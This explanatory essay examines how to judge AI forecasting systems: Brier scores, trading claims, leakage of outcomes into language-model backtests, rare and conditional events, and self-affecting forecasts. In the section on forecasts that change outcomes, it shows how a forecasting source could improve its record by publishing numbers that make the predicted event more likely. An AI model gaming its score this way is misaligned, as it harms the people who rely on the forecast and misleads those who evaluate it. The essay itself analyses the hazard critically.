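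Good Judgment contrasts this with superforecasters, who gave a 100% chance of a rate cut in September 2025, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was at one point below 90%. The superforecasters were right, but if the market was at 92%, their Brier score was only 0.0064 better. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* quotes an earlier *Financial Times* analysis that found superforecasters 30% more accurate than futures markets in 2024 and 2025. The Federal Reserve has eight scheduled meetings a year, so the 30% figure is based on about 16 decisions.

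Many of those decisions are also almost certain by the time the committee meets. Fortune (2026) reported that before the January 2026 meeting, 99% of traders on the prediction market Kalshi expected no change. A 99% forecast that comes true has a Brier score of 0.0001, which no forecaster can usefully improve on. A better test would compare forecasts made several months ahead, when traders still disagree.

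### Do trading profits prove accuracy?

Some forecasting companies offer their own profits as evidence of accuracy. An Astral Codex Ten article reports that one founder claimed his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and that another said his company was beating the stock market by 25%. The article links these claims to Preseen and FutureSearch, respectively. It later describes the Kalshi return as 100,000-fold, but $2 million is about 57,000 times $35. Neither claim comes with a published, audited list of trades.

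Trading is a live test and, in principle, a demanding one, because a trader makes money only by disagreeing with the price and being right often enough to cover the costs. But a final balance doesn't show how many times the trader was right.

Someone could turn $35 into $2 million by staking everything on 16 even bets in a row and winning them all. The chance of this is 1 in 65,536, but journalists would hear mainly from the winners. A skilled trader could get there more safely. With a 60% chance of winning each bet at even odds, the stake that makes money grow fastest in the long run is 20% of the balance. The typical growth rate per bet is then

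0.6 × ln(1.2) + 0.4 × ln(0.8) ≈ 0.020

At that rate, it would take about 540 bets to multiply the money by 57,000. This is plausible for a program that can trade on hundreds of markets a week, and a record of 540 independent bets would be strong evidence of skill, unlike a record of 16. The founder's trading history would show whether the number of bets was closer to 16 or 540.

Even real profits would not show that a system is accurate on questions someone else chooses. If a bet at even odds has a 60% chance of winning, the market price was off by ten percentage points. That seems hard to reconcile with ForecastBench, where no entry clearly beat the market. The likely explanation is that traders choose their questions. A bot can skip a thousand well-priced markets and bet on the three that are mispriced, whereas ForecastBench requires answers to nearly all its questions. The port authority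 needs a forecast of one particular strike, so it cannot choose its question.

Another explanation Alexander offers is that bots are fast and never get bored. A person might spend hours finding a mispriced market and be able to bet only a few thousand dollars before the price moves, while a bot can repeat the process all day. Such profits reflect speed and persistence as well as accuracy, and they may not last. The founder said he could not repeat his return because his AI had already taken the easy money and competitors with similar systems had arrived.

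The stock market claim is harder to assess because it is stated without a time period or a measure of risk. Suppose luck alone typically puts a portfolio's annual return 20 percentage points above or below the market's. A manager with no skill would then beat the market by at least 25 points about one year in ten. Alexander acknowledges that luck could explain the result, though he believes the founders.

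Both companies have also entered public contests, which provide better evidence than their profits. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament, Preseen's best bot came second of 173 and ranked 11th on the leaderboard that combined bots and Pros. FutureSearch's average score would have placed it among the top five bots, but it answered only 51 of the 297 questions, too few to rule out luck.

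## Why is a language model's backtest not a track record?

Live contests produce evidence slowly. ForecastBench accepts only two versions of a system each fortnight and reports scores after a 50-day delay, so a developer who wants to compare ten designs would wait more than three months for the last results. Backtests are much faster. In *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) compared 11 versions of a forecasting bot on 400 questions from autumn 2025. Testing one version took one to three hours and cost about $230.

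A person who made a forecast in 2021 could not know what would happen in 2022. A language model asked in 2026 to forecast as if it were 2021 may have read about the outcome in training or find it through a search engine. Sometimes the question itself reveals the answer.

### Questions that reveal their answers

In an example from Paleka and colleagues, someone asks in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II will live to be 100, and a researcher includes the question in a 2025 backtest because the answer is known by then. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could have resolved by 2025 only if she had died. A model that knows the year of the test can therefore answer "no" with certainty, without knowing anything about her health.

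Paleka and colleagues found the same flaw in published tests. Halawi's team tested their 2024 system, which was nearly as accurate as a human crowd, on questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. One was whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036, which could resolve by January 2024 only if the answer was "yes". At least 3.8% of the questions had this problem, as did at least 10% of those in another team's dataset. Researchers can avoid it by using a question only if they could have confirmed either answer by the time of the test, but this leaves fewer questions.

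Questions written from later news reports contain other clues. One dataset asks whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask this beforehand. Paleka and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the dataset's questions are similarly over-specific, though they admit this is subjective. For a more objective test, they trained a small language model from 2021 to predict the answers from the wording alone. It got more than 80% of the dataset's yes-or-no questions right, compared with 50% for random guessing. On questions from Metaculus and Manifold, it scored only 55% and 59%.

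### What a date filter lets through

Most forecasting bots search the web, so developers usually tell the search engine to return only pages from before the forecast date. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this on 393 resolved Metaculus questions, collecting about 100 pages for each. With Google's date filter, 71% of the questions had at least one page containing later information that strongly suggested the answer, and 41% had at least one page that stated the answer outright. For DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

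One question was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. With its date filter set to November 2021, Google returned a missile database that first appeared in 2017 but whose editors kept adding launches through 2023. It also returned a 2016 article whose text contained no later information but whose list of related stories mentioned a launch in December 2023. Checking the date printed on a page doesn't solve the problem, since one page that gave 2020 as its last update mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023. Omissions can also reveal information, since a model that finds a timeline of US conflict with Iran up to 2025 with no war listed before 2024 can infer that none broke out.

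El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect on accuracy, using 93 questions for which Google had returned at least one page that gave the answer. A language model had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.242 when it read only clean pages and 0.108 when it read the pages with major leaks. It scored 0.244 with no pages, so nearly all the apparent benefit of searching in this test came from leakage. Leaks would improve the score of a whole backtest less than this, because the researchers chose questions with severe leaks.

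Models that run their own searches show a similar effect. In *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave five models 61 past questions. With unrestricted access to the web, the models scored between 48 and 69 out of 100. When another model removed pages that contained later information or revealed the answer, the scores fell to between 23 and 35. Filtering errors may account for some of the drop. The filtering model had the correct answers, and Wang and colleagues point out that it once removed a legitimate forecast of an award nomination because the forecast had turned out to be right.

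A search engine can also leak information about later events through its ranking of old pages. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, Google prominently listed pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which became famous only after the COVID-19 pandemic began. They suspect that the engine ranks old pages using later knowledge, but cannot prove it. Removing individual pages would not help, because each one does predate the cutoff. A developer would need a simpler search method, such as matching words in a fixed archive, which might give worse results.

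### What the model already knows

A model without a search engine can still draw on outcomes in its training data. Developers publish a training cutoff, the date after which the data supposedly contains nothing, to tell users when a model's answers may be out of date. Researchers often assume that the data therefore can't include the outcomes of later events, but the cutoff doesn't guarantee this. Some companies apply it only to the main stage of training, and later stages may use newer data.

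Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023. When they asked about a meeting between Joe Biden and the Chinese president Xi Jinping that November, the model answered that it had no record of one. When the prompt gave its cutoff as November, it answered with the correct date. This may have been a lucky guess, since in October newspapers had already discussed a possible visit. Testing a model only on events after its release is safer than relying on its cutoff, but leaves even fewer questions. The usable period is already shrinking because companies now release models sooner after their cutoffs and replace them faster.

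Some researchers instead tell a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* with nine models and 477 questions. The models had much better Brier scores on questions that resolved before their cutoffs than on those that resolved afterwards. Telling them to use only knowledge from before 2023 closed 48% of this gap. When the researchers also asked for written reasoning, more than 98% of the rationales mentioned nothing from after the date, yet a gap remained. A rationale that mentions no later information is therefore poor evidence that the model didn't use any.

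### Why scores cannot separate leakage from recent knowledge

Researchers usually check for memorised outcomes as Li and colleagues did, by comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff. If the model does much better on the earlier questions, they suspect leakage. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, applied this check where leakage was impossible. They gave five leading models questions from ForecastBench that resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, then split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half.

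Four of the five models failed: GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061 in Brier score after allowing for how well the crowd had done. Their training data covered more of the events leading up to those outcomes, though it couldn't have included the outcomes themselves. For example, training data that ends in December includes recent polls for a January election, but its information about a June election is six months old by the time of the vote. The fifth model, MiniMax-M3, had the latest cutoff and therefore the shortest test period. When Zhang and Stadie tested all five on the same period, March to July 2026, no model's gap was larger than 0.017 or statistically significant.

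Some of the gap that Li and colleagues attributed to leakage may therefore come from legitimate recent knowledge. Testing more questions would not show how much, because on questions from before the cutoff a researcher can observe only the model's measured error, which is the error it would have made without leakage minus the reduction due to leakage. Suppose a model's Brier score is 0.15 on questions from before its cutoff and 0.20 on later ones. Each row of this table fits those scores exactly.

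| Honest error before the cutoff | Reduction due to leakage | Measured error before | Measured error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Zhang and Stadie prove that without outside information, leakage could have lowered the measured error by anything from zero to 1 minus that error. Here the measured error is 0.15, so the upper limit is 0.85. A larger backtest would measure the error more precisely but could not narrow that range. Equal scores before and after the cutoff don't prove that a backtest is free of leakage either, because the model might have scored worse on the earlier questions without it.

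### How much does a faint memory help?

A model doesn't need to remember an outcome clearly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie treat leakage as a pull towards the truth. If h is the honest forecast, y is the outcome (1 or 0) and w is the share of the distance that the leak moves the forecast, then

leaked forecast = (1 − w)h + wy

The squared error falls from (h − y)² to (1 − w)²(h − y)², so leakage reduces it by

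(h − y)² × w(2 − w)

Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would forecast 40%, and the event happens. Its squared error would be 0.6², or 0.36. A model that has fully memorised the outcome forecasts 100%, and its error is zero. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to 100%, to 70%, the error falls to 0.09, which gives the model 75% of the benefit of full memorisation. Moving three-tenths of the way, to 58%, gives it 51% of the benefit.

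The benefit of leakage also depends on how surprising the outcome was. If the model would have given the outcome a 90% chance without leakage, remembering it perfectly would reduce the squared error by only 0.01. Leakage therefore inflates scores most on surprising events, where apparent foresight would most impress a buyer.

To test the formula, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of an open-weight model on text that included invented news reports about 988 forecasting questions. The text was the same for both, except that only one copy's reports stated the outcomes. A single report with the outcome improved the average Brier score by about 0.01, half the gap between GPT-4.5 and superforecasters on ForecastBench in 2025. Sixty-four reports improved it by 0.063 overall, by 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and by 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted this pattern fairly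 well but overestimated the effect on the hardest questions, where the model made less use of the reports.

### Two ways to measure leakage

Researchers who know a model's exact training cutoff can estimate leakage by comparing its accuracy on questions that resolved just before the cutoff with its accuracy on questions that resolved just after. The model cannot have memorized outcomes from after the cutoff, so a sudden rise in error there is a sign of leakage, assuming that accuracy without leakage would change gradually over time. This method measures leakage only near the cutoff, and it can miss some even there because the training data may contain few reports of the latest events.

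Alternatively, researchers can use a control model that cannot have memorised any of the outcomes, such as an older one. Suppose the control's error rises from 0.19 on the earlier questions to 0.22 on the later ones, while the error of the model in the table rises from 0.15 to 0.20. Recent knowledge accounts for 0.03 of that model's 0.05 rise and leakage for the other 0.02, so its corrected error on the earlier questions is 0.17. The control can be less accurate overall, but this method assumes that, without leakage, both models' accuracy would have changed by the same amount. When Zhang and Stadie deliberately used a poor match, the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, their estimate of leakage in one model rose from 0.020 to 0.055.

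Researchers found one clear sign of leakage in current forecasting models when they compared GPT-5.5's forecasts of past events with forecasts that two related OpenAI models had submitted to ForecastBench before the events. GPT-5.5's advantage fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124), although only 60 of the 399 questions came from before the cutoff. Adding 0.078 to GPT-5.5's error would not reliably correct it, because the jump at the cutoff can overstate the benefit of leakage. In the experiment with planted reports, the jump was 0.052, about twice the true average benefit of 0.024, partly because most of the planted outcomes were "no", which made the model too inclined to answer "no" to later questions.

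Zhang and Stadie found no significant leakage in five other models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, using GPT-5 as the control. But their tests could reliably detect leakage only if it was at least about 0.05 to 0.10, and a much smaller amount could change a ranking. The tests also compared questions from before and after July 2025, so they would have missed leakage that affected both groups equally.

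### Layers of protection

Murphy chose models whose published cutoffs came before the 400 questions, then added four layers of protection against leaks through search and other tools:

- The search engine returns only pages dated before the forecast.
- A language model reads the results and discards any that contain later information.
- Tools that fetch data, such as share prices, stop at the forecast date.
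- The system blocks web addresses that might show how a question resolved.

Murphy then used a different language model to audit 2,272 search results from half of the questions. It flagged 341 as containing leaks, and the filter had removed 320 of these. The other 21 were among the 1,375 results that the bot received, which gives the 1.5% leakage rate that Murphy reports. The filter also removed 577 clean results, about 30% of the clean total, so the bot had less information than a live forecaster would have had.

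The 1.5% is a share of search results, not of questions, and a single result can reveal an answer. If the 21 leaks all concerned different questions, they would have affected about a tenth of the 200 questions in the audit. The auditor also made mistakes, and it could not count leaks that both models missed. The four layers also don't prevent a search engine from using later information to rank old pages.

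These gaps matter because Murphy compares the bot with systems that submitted their forecasts live. The bot beat Cassi's system by 3.0 points on the Brier Index, but any leak would have helped only the bot. Murphy also adjusted the bot's calibration using the outcomes of other questions in the test, which nobody could have known when the live forecasts were made. This adjustment made little difference to the score.

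Wang and colleagues' benchmark has stronger protection against later information. At least half of the search results come from an archive of about 20 million news pages captured before July 1, 2026. The archive's search method uses only its own contents, so later events cannot affect the ranking. A language model screens the remaining pages without seeing the question or the answer, and withholds any whose timing is unclear. It withheld 16.0% of the web pages. The researchers rechecked 3,087 pages more carefully and found that 14 (0.5%) should have been withheld but weren't.

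Wang and colleagues also asked the models to forecast without search. The best scored 55.0 on the Brier Index, only 5 points better than always answering 50%, so the models had probably not memorised many of the outcomes. The test could not rule out weak memorisation of a few. They also acknowledge that they wrote some of the questions when the outcomes were already visible, a problem that no search filter can correct.

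### What a careful backtest can establish

A backtest is most useful for comparing versions of the same system. When Murphy removed the running summary of evidence that the bot updates after each search, the bot's score fell by 3.0 points. Both versions used the same filtered search, so leakage is unlikely to explain much of the difference. Turning off web search lowered the score by 4.6 points, but that result is less certain because the version without search also lost any help from leaked pages.

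Bad results are also more trustworthy than good ones, since leakage usually makes forecasts look better. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, even the best system's squared error was only about 31% lower than that of a constant 50% forecast. On about a quarter of the questions, the systems did worse on average than that constant forecast. The systems' search records showed some of the reasons, such as relying on unofficial reports over newer official statements. Developers can fix mistakes like these without waiting for a live test.

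A well-filtered backtest may also show which systems are worth testing live. Chai and colleagues found that scores in their filtered backtest correlated strongly with scores on FutureX, a live contest for AI forecasters. They used the backtest to develop a system that had reached first place on the contest's eight-week leaderboard by June 17, 2026. Systems that did better in the backtest tended to do better live, but a system may still be less accurate live than it was in the backtest. A buyer needs to know how accurate it is live before acting on its probabilities.

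Paleka and colleagues acknowledge they have not proved that the flaws they found inflated any published result. Some impressive backtests may be accurate, but outsiders cannot easily tell which. Zhang and Stadie recommend testing on future events whenever possible. If a company shows the port authority a backtest on 500 past labour disputes, the authority can use it to decide whether to try the system. It can then start the track record with the system's first forecast of a dispute that is still unsettled.

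## Does a good record carry over to the question at hand?

Suppose the port authority builds such a record and, after a year, has 100 scored forecasts from one bot. The average Brier score is 0.14, much better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. But 80 of the questions were about published figures, such as monthly container traffic, and the bot averaged 0.10 on those. The other 20 were about negotiations, and on those it averaged 0.30, worse than always answering 50%. The authority wants to forecast a strike, so the overall average would mislead it.

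A record supports a new forecast only if the new question resembles the old ones in the ways that affect the forecaster's accuracy. Someone who can inspect the method may be able to work out what those ways are. For example, if a bot's code mostly looks up a data series and extends the trend, someone who reads the code would expect the bot to struggle with a question about a dispute that has no such series. Someone who can't inspect the method can sort past questions by subject or length and compare the scores, but has to guess which differences matter.

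### Subject and data

Good Judgment complains that ForecastBench relies too heavily on standard data series, such as share prices and temperatures. The benchmark's organisers consider its market questions a better test of judgement than its dataset questions, but Good Judgment objects that many of them are also about standard data. Its examples are whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record.

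The second example supports the objection better than the first. Temperature records are a good guide to the next July's temperatures, but a database of past goals can't settle which of two ageing footballers will play more minutes. It matters whether past data predict the answer, not whether a database will eventually contain it.

ForecastBench's questions are unevenly spread across subjects. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a 2024 count of 6,402 questions. Of these, 3,220 came from one database of armed conflict and protest and followed a few templates, while only 335 were about politics and government. About half of the questions from Polymarket were about sport.

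Accuracy varies by subject. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* tested language models on prediction-market questions and found large differences between categories. Giving the models news articles helped overall, but it also led them to put too much weight on rumours and recent events. The accuracy of human crowds also varies by subject. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

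There is much less evidence about the questions that clients pay for. Good Judgment reports that language models have not equalled its superforecasters in client work, but admits that the sample is small. In a February 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, many forecasters wrote that AI does well where data are plentiful and struggles with geopolitics, where data are sparse. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes these comments at length, but the comments are opinions rather than accuracy scores. A developer could test these opinions with a wider range of questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), who work for the forecasting company FutureSearch, used AI agents to write 1,499 varied questions and resolve them several months later.

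### Ten years ahead

Most scored forecasts cover weeks or months. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which often has to judge what a project will achieve in the long run, looked for evidence about forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Its reviewer searched for past studies, commissioned a new one, and concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from any of them.

Many of the old forecasts were too vague to score. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no definition of "reliable". Even precise forecasts could be hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 or over in 2000, but the two sources the researchers found for the true figure differed substantially. Forecasters rarely stated probabilities, and hardly any studies had a baseline, so nobody could tell whether a correct forecast had been difficult to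 make. Even the organisers of the most prominent exercises apparently never went back to check the results.

Tetlock's research avoids most of these problems but covers few long forecasts. In his study of experts, accuracy fell towards chance at around five years, though the reviewer found the decline smaller than commonly believed. Later 25-year results are encouraging for specialists in nuclear proliferation but not for specialists in borders.

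An AI system built in 2026 cannot have a live record of ten-year forecasts until 2036, and a ten-year backtest would contain the leaks described earlier. Anyone who uses its forecast for 2040 is therefore assuming that skill at predicting the next few months extends to predicting 14 years ahead.

### Rare events

We can learn very little from average scores about forecasts near zero. Suppose an explosion that closed the harbour would cost the port authority $50 million, and a safety system that would prevent it costs $1 million a year. If the annual chance of an explosion is 1%, the expected loss is $500,000 a year and the system isn't worth buying, but if the chance is 3%, the expected loss is $1.5 million and the system is worth buying.

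If a source answers 1% when the true probability is 3%, the authority chooses wrongly, but the source's expected Brier score is worse by only (0.03 − 0.01)², or 0.0004. Answering 45% when the true probability is 55% worsens the score by 0.01, which is 25 times as much. The average score therefore depends almost entirely on questions with uncertain answers, and a forecaster can make the first error in every 1% forecast without losing its place on a leaderboard.

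Paleka and colleagues give an example with 100 questions, half about events with a 50% chance and half about events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but can only answer 50% on the rest, for an average Brier score of 0.125 (lower is better). Another gives every rare event a 5% chance but scores 0.15 on the other questions, where the first scores 0.25. The second forecaster ranks higher, with an average of about 0.10, although a buyer worried about disasters should prefer the first.

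Calibration can mislead here too. Their other example is a conclave of 100 cardinals, one of whom will become pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated. A better-informed forecaster gives five favourites 10% each and the others 0.5% each, and one of the five wins. One in five of the 10% forecasts has come true, so this forecaster looks badly calibrated despite being far more useful. The informed forecaster gets a better Brier score, but only slightly, at 0.0085 compared with 0.0099 (lower is better).

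A buyer could separately check the forecasts to which the source gave about a 1% chance. If 30 out of 1,000 such events happened instead of the expected ten, that would be a clear warning. But most of those forecasts would probably be about share prices or sporting outsiders, and judging a weak football team's chances well is not much reason to trust a source about explosions.

### Conditional and causal questions

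Decision makers often want to know what will happen if they do something. A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if a condition is met, such as the chance of a strike if a mediator joins the talks. A causal forecast estimates how much the mediator would change that chance. The two can point in opposite directions, as in these 100 invented disputes.

| State of the talks | Mediator? | Disputes | Strikes | Strike rate |
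|---|---|---|---|---|
| Going badly | Yes | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| Going badly | No | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Going well | Yes | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| Going well | No | 40 | 8 | 20% |

Strikes followed 25 of the 50 disputes with a mediator (50%) and 16 of the 50 without one (32%). A forecaster who gave those conditional probabilities would be perfectly calibrated. But mediators reduced the chance of a strike whether the talks were going well or badly. The strike rate was higher with mediators only because people mostly call them when talks are going badly. If every dispute had a mediator, the overall strike rate would be 35%, and if none did, it would be 50%. A port authority that mistook the conditional forecasts for causal ones would decide against using a mediator.

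In Alexander's example, voters may elect Democrats because the economy is already bad, so a forecaster can correctly expect a worse economy after a Democratic victory even if the victory does no harm.

AI companies already sell conditional forecasts, but a good record on ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute told Alexander that when they tested AI systems about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones and seemed not to fully understand the concept. The researchers expect gradual improvement rather than a sudden jump. In November 2026, they thought AI was still worse at conditional questions than top superforecasters, and they would not guess how it compared with an average intelligent person.

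They also suggested turning conditional forecasts into causal ones by adding the other relevant factors as conditions. In the table, asking about good and bad talks separately gives the right answer in both cases. Ten yes-or-no factors would produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person to forecast but manageable for a bot. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something like this, but he knows of no study that measures how well it works. The method can work only if the list of factors includes those that influence both the decision and the outcome, and leaves out anything the mediator changes, such as the mood of later meetings, because holding that fixed would hide part of the mediator's effect.

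The many answers also have to be consistent with each other. If a bot puts the chance of a strike at 50% with a mediator, 32% without one and 60% overall, at least one number is wrong, because the overall chance must lie between the other two. Someone could place a set of bets against these numbers, called a Dutch book, that made money whatever happened. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, calculated the largest profit such bets could guarantee against language models' forecasts of share returns. They found substantial inconsistency, which grew when the events had more logical connections. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* explains that the company's system forecasts both branches together to keep them consistent. That should help with contradictions, but consistent numbers can still be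 wrong, and even correct ones can fail to measure a causal effect.

A track record can test only half of a conditional forecast, because the mediator either comes or doesn't. The institute's researchers plan to get around this with *Freeciv*, a free strategy game modelled on *Civilization*. They can play on from the same saved position many times to see how often each outcome occurs. They can also reload it, change one decision, measure the effect, and check whether the AI systems predicted it.

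Success in *Freeciv* would not prove that a system can forecast the effects of a real policy, because the game has fixed rules and far fewer hidden influences. Alexander argues that the experiment is worthwhile because accuracy might drop in a similar way in both settings as questions go from ordinary to conditional to causal. A system that can't distinguish the three kinds of question in the game is unlikely to do so in a labour dispute.

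### Progress in AI

Forecasters with excellent records can also all misjudge a new subject. In summer 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year, one of seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. On September 8, OpenAI announced that its agents had solved the one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. About 10,000 agents had worked on it for 88 hours, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The communities that maintain the proof-checking language Lean and its main library certified the proof the next day in *Lean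 verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

A single event that happens after being given a 5% chance proves little, because one in 20 such events should happen. But other forecasts also predicted slower AI progress than occurred. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with the results.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
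|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd, higher than average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

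Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median answer was that AI would not solve a problem of this kind until about 2054. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, but Todd found that their forecasts worked quite well if anything they expected within six months was given six to 18 months. This is a problem for anyone who selects forecasters by their records, because superforecasters, who have the best general records, did worse than company leaders, who have an obvious interest in sounding optimistic.

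These errors are correlated. Progress sped up after 2024, and a forecaster who expected it to return to the older, slower trend would have been wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue for the same reason. It might be fairer to count one large mistake than four, but for a buyer with a question about AI, that one mistake makes the whole set of answers unreliable. Comparing people's forecasts with bots' wouldn't have warned the buyer either, because both usually start from past frequencies and give extra weight to the status quo. That method works well for most political questions but badly when change is accelerating.

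A forecast can also mislead when readers see the number without the reasoning behind it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland gave a 2% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. He went as low as 2% because the question required the Clay institute to recognise the solution, which it won't do until at least two years after publication, so a proof would have had to appear by the end of 2025. The 2026 proofs came too late, so his 2% will earn an almost perfect score. A reader who saw only the number, or only the score, would wrongly conclude that he had been right to think AI was nowhere near solving one.

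For 2030, the median superforecaster and the median expert on the same panel both gave about 20%. Mayland gave a higher figure, mainly because Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had suggested in early 2025 that a solution might be a year and a half away. Mayland had to decide whether this was hype. Hassabis was nearly right about the timing, although OpenAI reached a solution first.

Forecasters also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. Bastani and colleagues reported in autumn 2025 that Nate Silver of FiveThirtyEight expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to take one or two. In July 2026, Bastani and colleagues' institute reported that AI had probably matched them.

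Skill at forecasting AI doesn't necessarily extend to its consequences. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on economic growth or employment by now, even though they underestimated the technology. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) describes the opposite pattern in *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves, then agents, but most of his political and cultural predictions failed. Extrapolating trends works well for forecasting benchmark scores but poorly for legislation.

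### A new version starts a new record

A supplier can replace a bot's language model, or the program that guides its research, and keep the same brand name. ForecastBench deals with this by listing dated versions, such as Cassi-2026-05-10. But a customer who buys "Cassi" in December may not get the system that received the score in July.

New versions are often better. The best bots went from far behind Metaculus's Pros in the second quarter of 2025 to almost level in summer 2026, so a buyer who still judged bots by their 2025 results would underrate them. But a version that is better on average can still be worse on one kind of question, and even a real improvement can hurt a user who has adapted to the old version. Suppose the port authority has learned that events its bot rates at 90% happen only 80% of the time, so it reads every 90% as 80%. If an update fixes the overconfidence and the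 authority keeps making this adjustment, it will fail to act on accurate 90% forecasts in cases where it should act only above 85%.

Frequent updates also leave little time to collect evidence. If a buyer needs 348 questions to confirm a modest advantage and the supplier changes the model every three months, the buyer would have to score almost four questions a day to finish before the version is replaced. The old version's record is still some evidence of the developer's competence, and therefore of how well the new version will forecast.

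### Forecasts that change the outcome

A record usually comes from a time when few people acted on the source's forecasts. Once people trust the source, its forecasts can change the events it predicts, even if nobody intends them to. Harford notes that predictions are often attempts to shape the future, and he is not reassured that accurate AI forecasts might come from systems controlled by some of the world's most powerful companies.

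Suppose a trusted source publishes its forecasts of dock strikes, and the employers read them. With no forecast, the chance of a strike would be 70%. The higher the published number, the more the employers offer the union, and each ten percentage points in the forecast lowers the chance of a strike by four. If f is the forecast, then

chance of a strike = 0.7 − 0.4f

Publishing a forecast of a 70% chance of a strike reduces that chance to 42%. The source was right about the chance of a strike if it had kept quiet, and its warning prevented 28 strikes in every 100 disputes. But its expected Brier score is 0.32, which is worse than if it had always answered 50%. The only forecast that matches the resulting chance of a strike is 50%, because 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5.

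A port authority that studied this record would see that events forecast at 70% happen 42% of the time, and might decide to read 70% as 42%. Suppose it then buys a private forecast for its own dispute, and the forecast is again 70%. The employers never see the forecast, so they don't improve their offer, and the chance of a strike is in fact 70%. The authority reads it as 42%, doesn't spend $500,000 on rerouting, and faces an expected loss of $700,000.

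Forecasts can also fulfil themselves. Suppose that when the published chance of a strike is above 50%, shippers send their cargo elsewhere, employers cut shifts, and the angry union strikes 80% of the time. When it is below 50%, the cargo keeps coming and the union strikes 20% of the time. Forecasts of 80% and 20% are then both perfectly calibrated, with the same expected Brier score of 0.16, but the first makes a strike four times as likely.

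If the shippers' reaction raised the chance of a strike to 90%, the source could improve its expected score to 0.09 by publishing 90%. The Brier score rewards honesty only when the forecast does not affect the outcome. Here, the source would build an excellent-looking record by making strikes more common and therefore more predictable.

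## How much weight should a decision maker give an opaque forecast?

Decision makers can treat an opaque forecast as a doctor treats a test result. The doctor doesn't need to know the chemistry of the test, only how often it comes back positive in people who have the disease and in people who don't. From the 1970s on, decision theorists including Peter Morris, Dennis Lindley, Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler applied the same reasoning to expert opinion. The strength of a 15% forecast as evidence depends on how often the source gives that forecast when the event follows and when it doesn't.

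### A 15% forecast that means 8%

Suppose the port authority has $1 million of perishable cargo that a strike would ruin, and can move it elsewhere for $100,000. Moving the cargo pays if the chance of a strike is above 10%, the cost divided by the loss. A source puts the chance at 15%. If that is right, the expected loss from leaving the cargo in port is $150,000, so the authority should move it. But of the last 100 disputes the source rated near 15%, only eight ended in strikes. If the true chance is 8%, the expected loss is $80,000 and the cargo should stay.

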